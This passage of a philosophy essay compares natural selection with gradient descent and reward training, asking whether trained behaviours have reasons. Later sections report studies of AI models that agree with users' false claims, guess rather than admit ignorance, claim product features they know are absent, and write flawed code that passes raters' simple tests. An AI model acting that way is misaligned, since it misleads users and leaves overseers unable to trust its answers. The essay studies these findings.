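To get from a population to a single network, Frank lets the individuals bunch more and more tightly around their mean. The slope of the best-fitting line then approaches the gradient at that point, and the population shrinks to a single list of values. Its variance also shrinks towards zero, so nothing would move if M still stood for variance. In this limit, he lets M stand for other ways of scaling a step. For gradient descent, M is the learning rate η, which is the same in every direction, and f is the downhill slope of the loss. The random batches supply ξ. Methods with *momentum*, which keep a weight moving in the direction it has been going, also use b.

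The two processes have the same equation, except that the learning rate, η, takes the place of the variance. An engineer picks the learning rate, whereas the variance measures how much the members of a population differ.

### One step of each

For the same loss, (θ − 3)², the gradient at θ = 1 is 2(1 − 3) = −4. With η = 0.1, one step moves the weight to 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

If a population has a mean θ of 1 and a variance of 0.1, and each individual's fitness is exp(−loss), then individuals with lower loss have more offspring. The logarithm of fitness is −(θ − 3)², which has a slope of 4 at θ = 1. To first order, selection moves the mean by the variance times this slope, 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the mean also moves to 1.4.

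The first-order result treats the slope as constant across the population, but the slope flattens towards 3. If the trait is normally distributed we can get the exact answer. Multiplying the bell curve by the fitness function gives another bell curve, and its mean is a weighted average of 1 and 3. The weight on 1 is 1/0.1 = 10 and the weight on 3 is 2:

(10 × 1 + 2 × 3)/12 = 1.33

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) proves a more general formula that gives the same figure. The gap between gradient descent and the population's mean shrinks as the population's variance falls. When the variance and the learning rate are both 0.01, gradient descent moves to 1.040 and the population's mean moves to 1.039.

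A second step separates them further. The flattening slope has also reduced the variance from 0.1 to 1/12, or about 0.083, because being higher helped individuals with high values less than being lower hurt those with low values. Without mutation, the population's mean now moves to 1.57. The weight moves to 1.72 because the learning rate stays at 0.1 until someone changes it. Natural selection uses up variation and depends on mutation to restore it, whereas gradient descent doesn't need variation.

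Grimmer works in the opposite direction from Frank. He starts with a population that reproduces asexually and mutates blindly, and asks which training methods would describe one of its lineages. Stochastic gradient descent meets this condition only with a specific amount of added noise. If the learning rate is constant, the noise must have the same variance as the mutations, and if the learning rate falls, more noise is needed. The popular optimizer Adam does not meet the condition until Grimmer changes how it handles momentum. His result is stricter than Frank's and supports the more modest conclusion that gradient descent can be modified to simulate evolution faithfully.

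### What the equation leaves open

Frank derives his law and says that at that point it is "simply a notational partition of change". The Price equation holds for any change in a weighted mean, whatever the cause. Suppose a storm washes most of the small pebbles off a beach and leaves the large ones. The mean size rises, and the rise equals the covariance between size and staying on the beach, but the size of the remaining pebbles has no purpose. Frank also applies the equation to the updating of beliefs by Bayes' rule, with the likelihood of the data in place of fitness. Grimmer complains that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative", because it sorts the parts of a training method but does not identify an evolutionary mechanism that would produce them.

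A shared equation therefore can't show that the two processes support the same kind of explanation. To show that, we need to know why the terms have their values, and the two processes differ in this respect in three ways.

One difference from natural selection is that gradient descent has no actual competitors. In a population, birds that didn't display existed and raised fewer young than those that did. A network has one value for each weight, and training uses the gradient to calculate how a slightly different value *would* affect the loss, without building the alternative network.

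Variation in gradient descent also has a direction, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help, and a helpful one can be identified only by what happens to the organisms that carry it. Frank describes natural selection as inductive because it starts from changes in frequency and builds up information about what works. Most learning algorithms are deductive on his account, since they start with a known measure of performance and calculate the next set of weights from it.

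The last difference is that gradient descent assigns credit to every weight separately, while natural selection acts on whole organisms. Suppose that one trait affects fitness with a slope of 4 and a second has no effect at all. Each has a variance of 0.1, and because individuals with more of one tend to have more of the other, their covariance is 0.05. Then Mf gives

- first trait: 0.1 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.4
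- second trait: 0.05 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.2

The useless trait increases too, because it occurs together with the useful one. Under gradient descent with η = 0.1, the useful trait changes by 0.4 and the useless one by 0. Gradient descent doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the loss, although training still can't distinguish features that always occur together in its data.

If a reason has to explain a trait by its effects, gradient descent has a stronger claim to having reasons than natural selection in one respect, because it ties each change more closely to its effect. But the lack of competitors matters more, because we said that the birds' display has a rationale only if variants without its benefit did worse, and no such variants existed in a network.

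But it would be strange if a behaviour had a rationale only when someone had built the alternatives that failed. Some training methods do build them. Frank describes evolution strategies, which try many slightly different weight settings, score each one, and move towards those that did best. Whitelam and colleagues, whose 2021 work Grimmer discusses, changed a network's weights at random and accepted or rejected each change with a probability that depended on its effect on the loss. They showed that this approximates gradient descent with some noise. Imagine two networks with identical weights, one trained this way and one by gradient descent. In both, each weight has its value because of how that value affects the loss. If agreeing with users has a rationale in one network, it is hard to see why it should lack one in the other.

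The harder case is a marble in a bowl. It also follows a slope, and if we shake the bowl gently, it seems to meet Arthur's conditions. Its position varies at random, positions near the bottom last longer, and each position is close to the one before. Yet there is no reason, in Dennett's sense, for the marble to be at the bottom. One reply is that being at the bottom has no effect that helps bring the marble there. A weight, by contrast, moves because of what it contributes to the network's output and so to the loss.

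Another reply uses Arthur's notion of a complex adaptation, one that a random search would take an extremely long time to find. Repeatedly placing a marble at random would soon land it near the bottom of the bowl. If a network had just 100 weights with two settings each, and only one combination worked, random guessing would take about 10³⁰ tries on average. Real networks have many good combinations, but they also have billions of weights, and nobody would find a working chatbot by guessing.

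Gradient descent is therefore not strictly selection among variants. It meets the definition in step 2 of the argument only if calculated alternatives count as variants. But the weights do end up as they are because of their effects, which is the feature that matters most for a "what for" explanation.

### Why reinforcement learning is closer to selection

If the next word in a training text is "Canberra", training makes that word more likely even if the model would never have written it. In reinforcement learning the model has to produce an answer before anything can reward it. The standard update, called a *policy gradient*, is

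Δθ = η(R − b)∇log π(a)

This is the simple rule for reinforcement learning again, with π(a) as the probability of the answer a and a baseline b subtracted from the reward R. The baseline is usually an average reward and is unrelated to Frank's bias. Answers become more likely if they score above the baseline and less likely if they score below it.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model has only two replies, to agree or to correct the user. The probability of agreeing is σ(θ), with the same σ as in the formula for a probe, and θ starts at 0, so the probability starts at 50%. Raters give agreement a reward of 1 and correction 0.6, so the baseline is 0.8, and η is 1. If the model agrees, the gradient of log π is 0.5 and θ changes by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the model corrects the user, the gradient is −0.5 and θ changes by −0.2 × −0.5, which is also 0.1. Either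 way, the probability of agreeing rises to about 52.5%.

Averaged over both replies, the step is

average Δθ = η × π(1 − π) × (difference in reward)

where π is the probability of agreeing. The factor π(1 − π) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and it is the same 0.25 that we had for the birds when half of them displayed. Multiplied by the difference in reward, it gives the covariance between agreeing and being rewarded. So the variance that dropped out of ordinary gradient descent is back, and it now measures how much the model's own answers differ. If the model agreed only 1% of the time, the average step would fall from 0.1 to 0.004, and if it never agreed, raters could not reinforce agreement however much they liked it.

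The competitors are also real, since the model does write answers that score badly, and those become rarer. The variation is blind in one important respect, because the model draws its answer before anyone scores it. Earlier training does affect which answers are likely, though. The direction ∇log π(a) makes the answer a more probable, whether it is good or bad, and only the score determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one. In ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, the gradient itself points towards better performance.

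Credit also becomes coarser, since in the simplest version a single reward applies to the whole answer. If raters like a reply because it is friendly, training makes its false statement about Sydney more likely too, much as the useless trait increased along with the useful one.

Training on rewards still lacks literal reproduction, since no answer is the parent of another. But a rewarded answer changes the weights so that similar answers become more frequent, a pattern psychologists call the Law of Effect in animals. This seems enough to meet the definition in step 2, since answers arise and some spread because of the rewards they earn. The case for reasons in training is therefore stronger for a habit that a chatbot acquired from rewards than for one it picked up from text.

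### Whether a reason needs a beneficiary

Pushing the other eggs out of the nest benefits the cuckoo chick, so we may also want to know who benefits from a model's output when the loss falls or the reward rises.

The network is a poor candidate, because it doesn't maintain itself as a cuckoo does, and a lower loss doesn't protect its weights from the next update. A good score may help a model stay in use, because developers tend to keep models that score well. But that is selection among finished models, and it doesn't explain why a particular training step made agreement more likely.

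We could instead say that the beneficiary is whatever persists, such as a circle in the addition network or the habit of agreeing. This would parallel the view that adaptations are for the good of genes. But "good for the habit" would then mean only that the habit became more common. Anything that spreads would count as a beneficiary, so the large pebbles would benefit from the storm.

The developers are more plausible candidates, because they want the loss to fall and built the process that lowers it. This makes a trained network look like the ball bearing, which is round because somebody wanted wheels to turn freely. But the maker of a ball bearing knows why it should be round, while a developer who rewards answers that people like may not know that agreeing with false claims is one way to earn the reward. Similarly, a breeder who selects cows for their milk may spread a hormone variant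 she has never heard of. She has the aim in mind but doesn't represent the reason the variant serves it.

Developers may not benefit from the result, though. They probably don't want a chatbot that tells people Sydney is the capital of Australia, and users who believe it are worse off. Agreeing with the user is good only by the measure used in training. One could answer that a rationale needs only such a measure. Dennett's forced moves are conditional, and "if the reward is to rise, agree with the user" can be true even if no one is better off.

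However, such conditionals are too easy to produce. It is just as true that if the reward is to fall, the model should correct the user. Something has to make one of these ends the relevant one. For living things, it is the fact that lineages that die out no longer exist to have traits. In training, it is the sign in the update rule. If an engineer replaced the minus in θ → θ − η∇L with a plus, the same network on the same data would move towards the highest loss it could reach, and everything that had counted in favour of an output would count against it.

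So a reason needs an end but not a beneficiary. In training, the people who write the loss or set the reward supply the end, whereas nobody supplied the cuckoo's. The connection between a network's particular output and the end people set for it can still be free-floating, as when agreeing earns reward and nobody has noticed, including the people who set the reward.

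## What exactly a trait or a learned feature was selected for

Drawing predators away and exercising the wings would be different reasons for the broken-wing display, even if every display did both. So if free-floating rationales exist, natural selection must be able to favour a trait for one of its properties and not for another that always comes with it. Jerry Fodor denied that a process without a mind can do this. If he was right, training a network can't do it either.

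### The sorting toy

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, explains the difference between selection *of* and selection *for* with a toy he first described in 1984. The toy is a container with several disks inside, one above another. The top disk has large holes, and each lower disk has smaller holes than the one above it. The container also holds large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. If we turn it upside down and shake it, all the balls fall to one end. If we then turn it upright and shake it, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow balls settle in the middle and the green balls reach the bottom.

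The balls at the bottom are all green and all small, so there was selection of green balls and selection of small balls. But there was selection only for being small, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through the holes. In biology, there is selection of a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection for the trait if having it *causes* them to survive and reproduce better.

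Biologists routinely use this distinction. For example, when two genes lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together, there can be selection of both but selection for only one.

### Fodor's objection

Fodor's *Against Darwinism* starts from frogs that snap at flies. Suppose flies are the only small dark things that fly past these frogs. A frog built to snap at flies would then catch the same food and leave the same number of descendants as one built to snap at small dark things. The two would differ only if something else small and dark flew past, such as shotgun pellets, which the second frog would snap at and the first would ignore. If that never happened while frogs were evolving, was the snap selected for catching flies or for catching small dark things?

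Fodor thinks the answer depends on whether, if flies and small dark things had not coincided, frogs that hunted flies would have done better than frogs that hunted small dark things. He finds only two candidates for what could make such a counterfactual true: the intentions of whoever does the selecting, and laws of nature.

When two properties occur together, a breeder's intentions can settle which one she selects for. Fodor imagines a granny who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, but she selects for market value and not for roots, because she wants to make money. If buyers began to prefer zinnias with small roots, she would breed those instead. Natural selection has no intentions, so it can't settle the matter this way.

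Laws could also settle which trait was selected for, since a law covers cases that never come up. But Fodor doubts that there are any laws about which traits win, because so much depends on circumstances. Being green helps an animal hide in green surroundings, but it may also hide the animal from its mates. Neither big nor small animals win in general, and there are plenty of both. He compares evolutionary explanations to the claim that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for a cavalry charge. That may well be true, but no law connects mud with the outcomes of battles, and historians could have told an equally plausible story if Napoleon had won. Fodor concludes that there is very likely no such thing as selection for a trait. If he is right, a biologist could still tell the history of the broken-wing display, but no fact would make luring predators the reason for it.

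### What causal tests can settle

Sober's first reply in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) is that selection for a trait is a causal notion. Denying that it ever happens means denying that having a trait ever caused an organism to survive or reproduce better. But biologists have excellent evidence that resistance to DDT helped agricultural pests do so, and Sober concludes that one of Fodor's premises is false.

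Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later developed the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They accept that we can usually separate causes from things that merely accompany them. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can try the whisky without the ice and then the ice without the whisky. But they deny that natural selection can separate them. Sober answers that biologists separate traits in the same way. We could ask how an animal would fare if its heart made its usual noise without pumping blood, or pumped blood silently. Where two genes always occur together, geneticists can disable one, then the other, then both. Although the experimenters have minds, they discover a fact about a process that has none. If one trait causes success and the other doesn't, that already *is* selection for the first, so nothing further has to "distinguish" the two.

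Sober also rejects the claim that there are no suitable laws, citing R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose that a population of 60 males and 40 females mates at random and has 120 young. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 120/60 = 2 offspring and females average 120/40 = 3. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents that produce only daughters will have more grandchildren than parents that produce only sons. There is therefore selection for producing daughters, and there would be selection for producing sons if the numbers were reversed. Sober regards such models as mathematical truths, so one may hesitate to call them laws, but they support counterfactuals, which is all that Fodor's argument requires of a law.

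Fodor concedes that the toy sorts objects by shape (he misremembers it as sorting round marbles from square ones) and not by colour, and says we know this from how the toy works. This damages his argument, because how a device works is neither an intention nor a law of selection. As Sober observes, Fodor has therefore allowed a third thing that can make the counterfactuals true, and nature presumably contains many such mechanisms.

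This seems to me the decisive reply to the general objection, but it doesn't tell us how many properties a causal test can separate. According to *The natures of selection*, a later critique of Sober, there is no good principled way to say which features of a population contribute to its members' fitness. The toy has a short list of candidates, size and colour, but we have to draw up the list for the frog ourselves.

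### Flies, food and protein

If we fed some frogs flies bleached white and others dark pellets, the first group would presumably thrive and the second would starve. So the darkness of what frogs caught was not what helped them in the past. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan likewise rules out "small dark speck" and "shadow crossing the retina" as descriptions of what the frog's visual signal is about, because neither plays a direct part in how a flick of the tongue leads to the next generation of frogs.

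Did the success of the frog's tongue depend on catching a fly, something nutritious, or particular protein molecules? Ordinary flies contain nutrients, so a frog can't catch one without catching food. A nourishing pellet would do as well as a fly, which favours "food" over "fly", but flies provided the food every time. Millikan thinks the right level of description is vague here and that no principle will remove the vagueness.

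She describes another kind of indeterminacy that arises when selection pulls a trait in two directions. The peacock's tail is supposedly a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. Similarly, one nerve signal might serve two purposes that need slightly different information, and its content would then be equivocal. If a trait served two purposes, we could not find out which was the real one by gathering more evidence. By contrast, we may never find out what a long-extinct animal used its crest for, but our ignorance doesn't make the history indeterminate.

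Millikan's main point is that such indeterminacy about one trait's function does not spread to other traits. Whether the frog's tongue is for catching flies or food, for example, has no bearing on what its heart is for. She contrasts this with W. V. Quine's view of translation, on which doubt about one word spreads to the rest of the language because a translator can change the meaning she gives to one word if she compensates by changing others. Natural selection has no beliefs and makes no inferences, so nothing connects its products in this way.

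A function can also extend to cases that never occurred before. Millikan says that her digestive system was designed to digest french fries, though no ancestor ever ate them, because this follows logically from what it was designed to digest. Our feet also flatten carpets when we walk, but this is only a causal consequence of how we are built, and our feet aren't for flattening carpets. We can therefore apply a rationale to new cases if we have stated it correctly.

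### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett agrees that there is indeterminacy but thinks it goes deeper and does no harm. His example is a device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. It makes mistakes, since the right kind of metal slug will also put it into its accepting state. Between 1966 and 1984 Panama issued quarter-balboas struck from the same stock as American quarters, and such machines accepted both. If someone installs the device in Panama to accept quarter-balboas, a quarter-balboa now counts as correct and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

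For Dennett, whether a coin-checking device already detects a quarter-balboa the first time it accepts one depends on why the device is there. If the owner of a Panamanian drinks franchise chose it because it accepts those coins, the first acceptance counts as a success. If it arrived by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing, although the owner may soon see its value and keep it for that. Dennett adds in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) that no deeper fact settles which responses are errors. We could describe the device in purely physical terms without mentioning errors, but then it would be hard to explain why engineers improve it when slugs become common.

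Dennett applies the same reasoning to organisms. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. In nature, hardly anything looks like that except another animal facing you. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that the circuits in effect detect that someone is looking at you. We could call them symmetry detectors, or detectors of predators, mates and rivals. Dennett thinks the second description is much more informative about why animals have them, but that where several interpretations are well supported, no fact makes one of them the right one.

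This is usually harmless for a biologist, because either description explains why the circuit is useful. It matters when we want to know whether an animal has made a mistake. If a fish flees from a symmetrical pattern on the wall of its tank, the circuit has worked properly if it is a symmetry detector, but has given a false alarm if it is a predator detector. Millikan would call it a false alarm, because the fish's ancestors gained from escaping predators and not from escaping symmetry. I think she is right about this case, because we can separate the two properties, as when the fish sees a symmetrical pattern with no predator present. Her answer doesn't help when the two properties never had different effects.

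### Whether selection for needs a mind in the description

Dennett's 1993 paper replies to two commentators. One of them, Jon Ringen, argued that we can make sense of selection for a trait without talk of "what Mother Nature had in mind". In Ringen's view, Dennett could either side with biologists who explain purposes away by a mechanism or accept that purposes are real and irreducible.

Dennett holds that explaining a trait by its purpose and explaining an action by a person's aims are one kind of explanation at very different time scales, and that both rely on idealisation. A biologist looking for real cases of selection for a trait faces practical difficulties she can't remove, and gets past them by asking what would have made sense. Ringen had cited snails whose parasites castrate them, and held that principles of optimality predict that the best response to the parasite will emerge.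 Dennett answers that it may not emerge, in which case the snails may die out along with the parasites, or the two may settle into a rough cycle. We can work out the rationale only with hindsight. He also doubts that human designers are so different, because some engineers adopt a good solution if it occurs to them but can't be relied on to think of it.

The snails show that a good reason for a trait does not guarantee that the trait will evolve, but not that we need intentional language to say what selection for a trait *is*. Sober's definition mentions causes, survival and reproduction, but nothing mental. Millikan also thinks that biologists would miss important patterns if they gave up talk of functions, but not if they gave up talk of nature's beliefs and reasonings. Ringen's argument seems stronger than Dennett's on this point. Dennett's case for intentional language is stronger when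 it concerns how biologists arrive at hypotheses, as with the bird's soliloquy.

### Two inputs that always go together

The same question arises for a network whose training data never separate two properties. Take a model that estimates how many meals a frog would find in a picture, from the number of flies, x₁, and the number of wings, x₂. Each fly is one meal and has two wings, so x₂ = 2x₁ in every training example. The model's output is

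ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights start at 0. For a picture with one fly, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and the right answer is 1. With the loss (ŷ − 1)², the gradient is 2(ŷ − 1)x₁ = −2 for the first weight and 2(ŷ − 1)x₂ = −4 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. The output is now

0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1

When training ends with zero loss, the wings contribute four times as much to the output as the flies do. Their number is twice as large, so they get twice the weight, and the model then multiplies that weight by the larger number. The calculation is the same whether the designers cared about flies or wings.

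The difference depends on the unit in which we count wings, not on any advantage wings have as evidence. If we counted wings in fours, each fly would have x₂ = 0.5, and the wings would supply a quarter as much of the output as the flies. The starting weights matter too. If they had been 0.5 and −0.25, the initial output would again have been 0 and the step would have been the same, but the final weights would have been 0.7 and 0.15, and flies would have supplied 70% of the output.

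Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 gives the right answer on every training example. The pairs give different answers only when the number of wings isn't twice the number of flies. For a fly that has lost its wings, the model that started at zero estimates 0.2 meals and the other model estimates 0.7. For two loose wings, they estimate 0.8 and 0.3. The gradient measures how the loss on the training examples would change if a weight were slightly different, but not what the loss would be if there were wingless flies, which is the counterfactual Fodor asked about.

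This case is not quite like the toy, because both of the model's inputs affect its output, whereas a ball's colour doesn't affect whether it gets through a hole. If we cut the connection from the wings, the output falls to 0.2 and the loss rises to 0.64. If we cut the one from the flies, the output falls to 0.8 and the loss rises only to 0.04. A causal test can therefore distinguish two perfectly correlated inputs. Here it shows that the model relies on both, but more on wings. That result is specific to this model and how we count, and it doesn't establish anything about what frogs eat.

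### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of this problem in a trained agent is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The agent learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of each level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward by touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level and picked it up only if it was in the way.

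They also placed the coin at random, instead of at the end of the level, in some of the training levels. Doing this in as few as 2% of them made the agent much less likely to ignore the coin.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem, as if it had learned the colour and not the shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that the agents picked out the goal by a particular colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and agents trained identically except for the random seed could have different preferences. The seed has the same role here as the starting weights in the model of flies and wings.

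*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a more recent successor, addresses how to give the rare separating examples more influence on training. It compares training for the highest average reward with training for the lowest worst-case *regret*, the gap between the best reward available on a level and the reward the agent gets. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and lies somewhere other than the right end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right and misses the coin there still averages 9.99, so training for average reward has little to correct. Its regret on that one level, however, is 10, the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can come close to the best average while pursuing the wrong goal, but can't come close to the lowest worst-case regret that way. In experiments on small grid worlds,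 existing methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

### How finely a reason can be stated

CoinRun agents were selected for getting the coin, though it may look as if they were selected for running right. The game gave a reward for touching the coin and none for reaching the end of the level, so running right was reinforced because it led to the coin. Similarly, the frog's habit of snapping at small dark things was selected because it led to food. We should distinguish what a habit responds to from why it was selected.

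We can often say more exactly why a habit was favored in a trained network than in an animal, because engineers write the rule that gives the reward. In CoinRun, a line of code specifies what is rewarded, while nobody can say whether the frog's tongue is for catching flies or for catching food. When human raters give the reward, as they do for many chatbots, it is much harder to tell which property of an answer they responded to.

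The reward does not explain why the agent learned to run right *rather than* to head for the coin. Both habits would have earned the same reward in every training level, so neither had an advantage that could be the reason the agent learned it instead of the other. As with the circles that survived in the addition network, the outcome has a cause (a "how come") but no reason (a "what for").

When the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the levels, heading for it brought more reward than running right, so there was a reason for the agent to learn to head for the coin rather than to run right. Training can therefore supply a reason for one habit over another only where the two led to different reward or loss during training. Moving the coin after training shows what the agent has learned to respond to, but it can't add to the reasons the agent learned it.

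## How training can supply a reason for answers that depart from what a model represents

Agreeing with a false claim and correcting it can earn a chatbot different rewards, unlike running right and heading for the coin in CoinRun, which earned the same reward during training. If raters approve of agreement more often, that difference can explain why the chatbot agrees, even if it internally represents the claim as false.

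### Agreement that earns approval

Suppose that users keep telling a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model can agree or correct them, and it agrees with probability π = σ(θ), which is 0.2 at the start. Internally, it gives the users' claim a *credence*, or degree of confidence, of 0.1. Raters approve of agreement 80% of the time and of correction 50% of the time, so the expected rate of approval is

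0.8π + 0.5(1 − π) = 0.5 + 0.3π

At π = 0.2 this comes to 56%. The slope of σ(θ) is π(1 − π), so the gradient of expected approval is

0.3π(1 − π) = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.048

This example uses the average policy-gradient step again, with new invented numbers. With a step size of 10, θ rises by 0.48, from about −1.39 to −0.91, and π rises to about 0.29. Two more steps raise π to 0.43 and then 0.61. The model now agrees more often than not, though its credence is still 0.1.

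The credence appears nowhere in the calculation. If it had been 0.001 or 0.9, π would have risen by exactly the same amount.

The reason the model comes to agree is that agreement wins approval 30 percentage points more often than correction does. Each rater judged one answer at a time and may never have thought about agreement as such. The 30-point gap is a fact about thousands of judgements, and it raises π whether or not anyone calculates it. The training program doesn't contain the figure either, since it handles the rewards for individual answers. Many developers now know that raters like agreement, so somebody may well represent the reason a present-day chatbot agrees. But the gap had the same effect before they knew, and whether the reason is the model's own is a separate question.

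The result would change if some raters checked facts. Suppose a share f of them look up the capital, and always approve of correction and never of agreement, while the rest behave as before. Agreement then wins approval at a rate of 0.8(1 − f) and correction at a rate of 0.5(1 − f) + f. These rates are equal when f is 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. Above that share, training favours correcting the user. The truth therefore affects the reward only through what raters know. The model's credence would also start to matter indirectly, because a model that used it to decide when to agree would earn more approval.

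The calculation treats the credence and the reply as separate. A real network produces both with the same weights, so a training step that makes agreement more likely could also raise the credence. If the credence rose to 0.9, the model would be wrong about Australia, and its answer would no longer depart from what it represents. We can't tell from the reward alone whether training has changed the credence or only the reply.

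### Guesses that earn marks

Suppose that a model taking a test has a credence of 0.25 in its best answer to a question. A correct answer scores 1, while an error and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess then scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 on average, which is more than the model would get for saying "I don't know". If an error instead loses 3 points, a guess scores 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 on average, and the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

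For any penalty k there is a credence t at which guessing and abstaining pay the same. Setting t − (1 − t)k to zero gives k = t/(1 − t), so a penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile only above 75%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests use this penalty and state the threshold in their instructions. (They list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, apparently by mistake, since their own formula gives 3.)

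Kalai and colleagues prove that if correct answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten widely used language-model tests they examined graded answers this way. The tenth used a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. They argue that models keep guessing because developers optimise them for such tests.

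Unlike in the first calculation, credence matters here, because it determines which answer the model guesses. But guessing beats abstaining whether the credence is 0.01 or 0.25. The departure also takes a different form, because the model flatly asserts its best guess, which it represents as probably wrong but not as less likely than the alternatives. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

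The reason for guessing is that a guess sometimes scores points and an admission of ignorance never does. This reason is less free-floating than the reason for agreement, because many people have represented it, including every student who has filled in the last answers of a multiple-choice exam at random. A model could also have learned from texts about exams that guessing can raise a score. The people who designed the tests, however, may have chosen the scoring scheme because it is easy to mark, without wanting to encourage bluffing.

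Kalai and colleagues support their account with proofs and a survey of tests, not a training experiment. A test score doesn't change any weights by itself, but it affects a model if developers use similar grading as a reward, or train several versions and keep the one that scores best.

### What the inference assumes

Philosophers do not seem to have applied Dennett's term to gradient descent in print, so the claim that either calculation yields a free-floating rationale is an inference. It relies on Dennett's claim that there can be reasons nobody represents, which Rouse would reject here, and on the similarity between selection and training on rewards. It also assumes that the rewards in the case at hand favoured answers that departed from what the model represented. Researchers have to check this for each model and habit.

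*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) comes close to Dennett's idea without using his term. It adapts a scale of deception in animals to machines. The lowest level includes the stick insect, whose body misleads predators whatever the insect does. The same level includes the generator from a pair of competing networks. Training adapts the generator to make images that the other network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones, but the generator doesn't decide to mislead in any particular case.

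The middle of the scale covers responses to a cue, such as an opossum playing dead or a dog whining because it has learned that this gets it into the garden. The top includes the poker player who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Past benefits are enough to explain how the stick insect, the opossum and the dog deceive. Smith and colleagues use the scale to decide which examples should count when researchers test a detector for strategic deception.

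### What training for approval did

An experiment with a virtual shop closely resembles the first calculation. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two small language models from Meta before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In each scenario, the model advised a buyer who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but could see only the prices. The model either knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it didn't, or had no information about it. There were 1,200 scenarios of each kind. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the feature was present.

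| What the model knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If we convert these percentages to values of θ, training moved θ by about 3.0 where the model had no information and by about 2.8 where it knew that the feature was absent, so knowing that the claim was false reduced the shift only slightly. More than 80% of the trained model's answers earned the top rating, yet *paltering* (making true but misleading statements) reduced the value of buyers' choices nearly twice as much after training as before.

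To find out what the models believed, Liang and colleagues asked them about the same matter in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the models gave to the first word or symbol of each possible answer. The models' claims changed much more than these probabilities did. The researchers conclude that the models were more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it.

They also measured indifference to truth with a single number,

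index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between a model's credence in a statement and whether it asserts the statement. The index is 0 if assertions follow credences perfectly and 1 if they have no linear relation to them. It rose by 0.285 with training.

The index can rise without any increase in indifference if a model lowers its bar for asserting things. Suppose a model's credences are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each for a fifth of all statements. If it asserts everything above 0.4, r is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If it asserts everything above 0.2, r falls to 0.71 and the index rises to 0.29, though its assertions still depend entirely on its credences. Part of the measured rise could reflect a lower bar. The table supports this reading to some extent, because the trained model still claimed a feature more often when it knew the feature was present than when it knew it was absent.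 But even with a lower bar, asserting something one believes is probably false is a departure from what one represents.

An older study shows that misleading answers can become more common even when there is no evidence that the model represented the truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, or on a substitute for it, in two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, it wrote programs, and people had ten minutes to judge each one. The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. People also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 points on the passages and 18.3 on the programs.

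The programming task shows how the reward could cause this. The researchers noticed that people usually try only a few simple tests on a program, so in training they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed the tests people thought of. On the passages, it learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

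Wen and colleagues then tested their own models with a probe that had almost perfectly detected a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The probe did no better than chance. Perhaps the models had no internal sign that their answers were wrong, or perhaps they had one that differed from the sign the probe detects. The misleading answers may well have had a rationale, but the experiment does not show that they departed from anything the models represented.

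### What shows a departure

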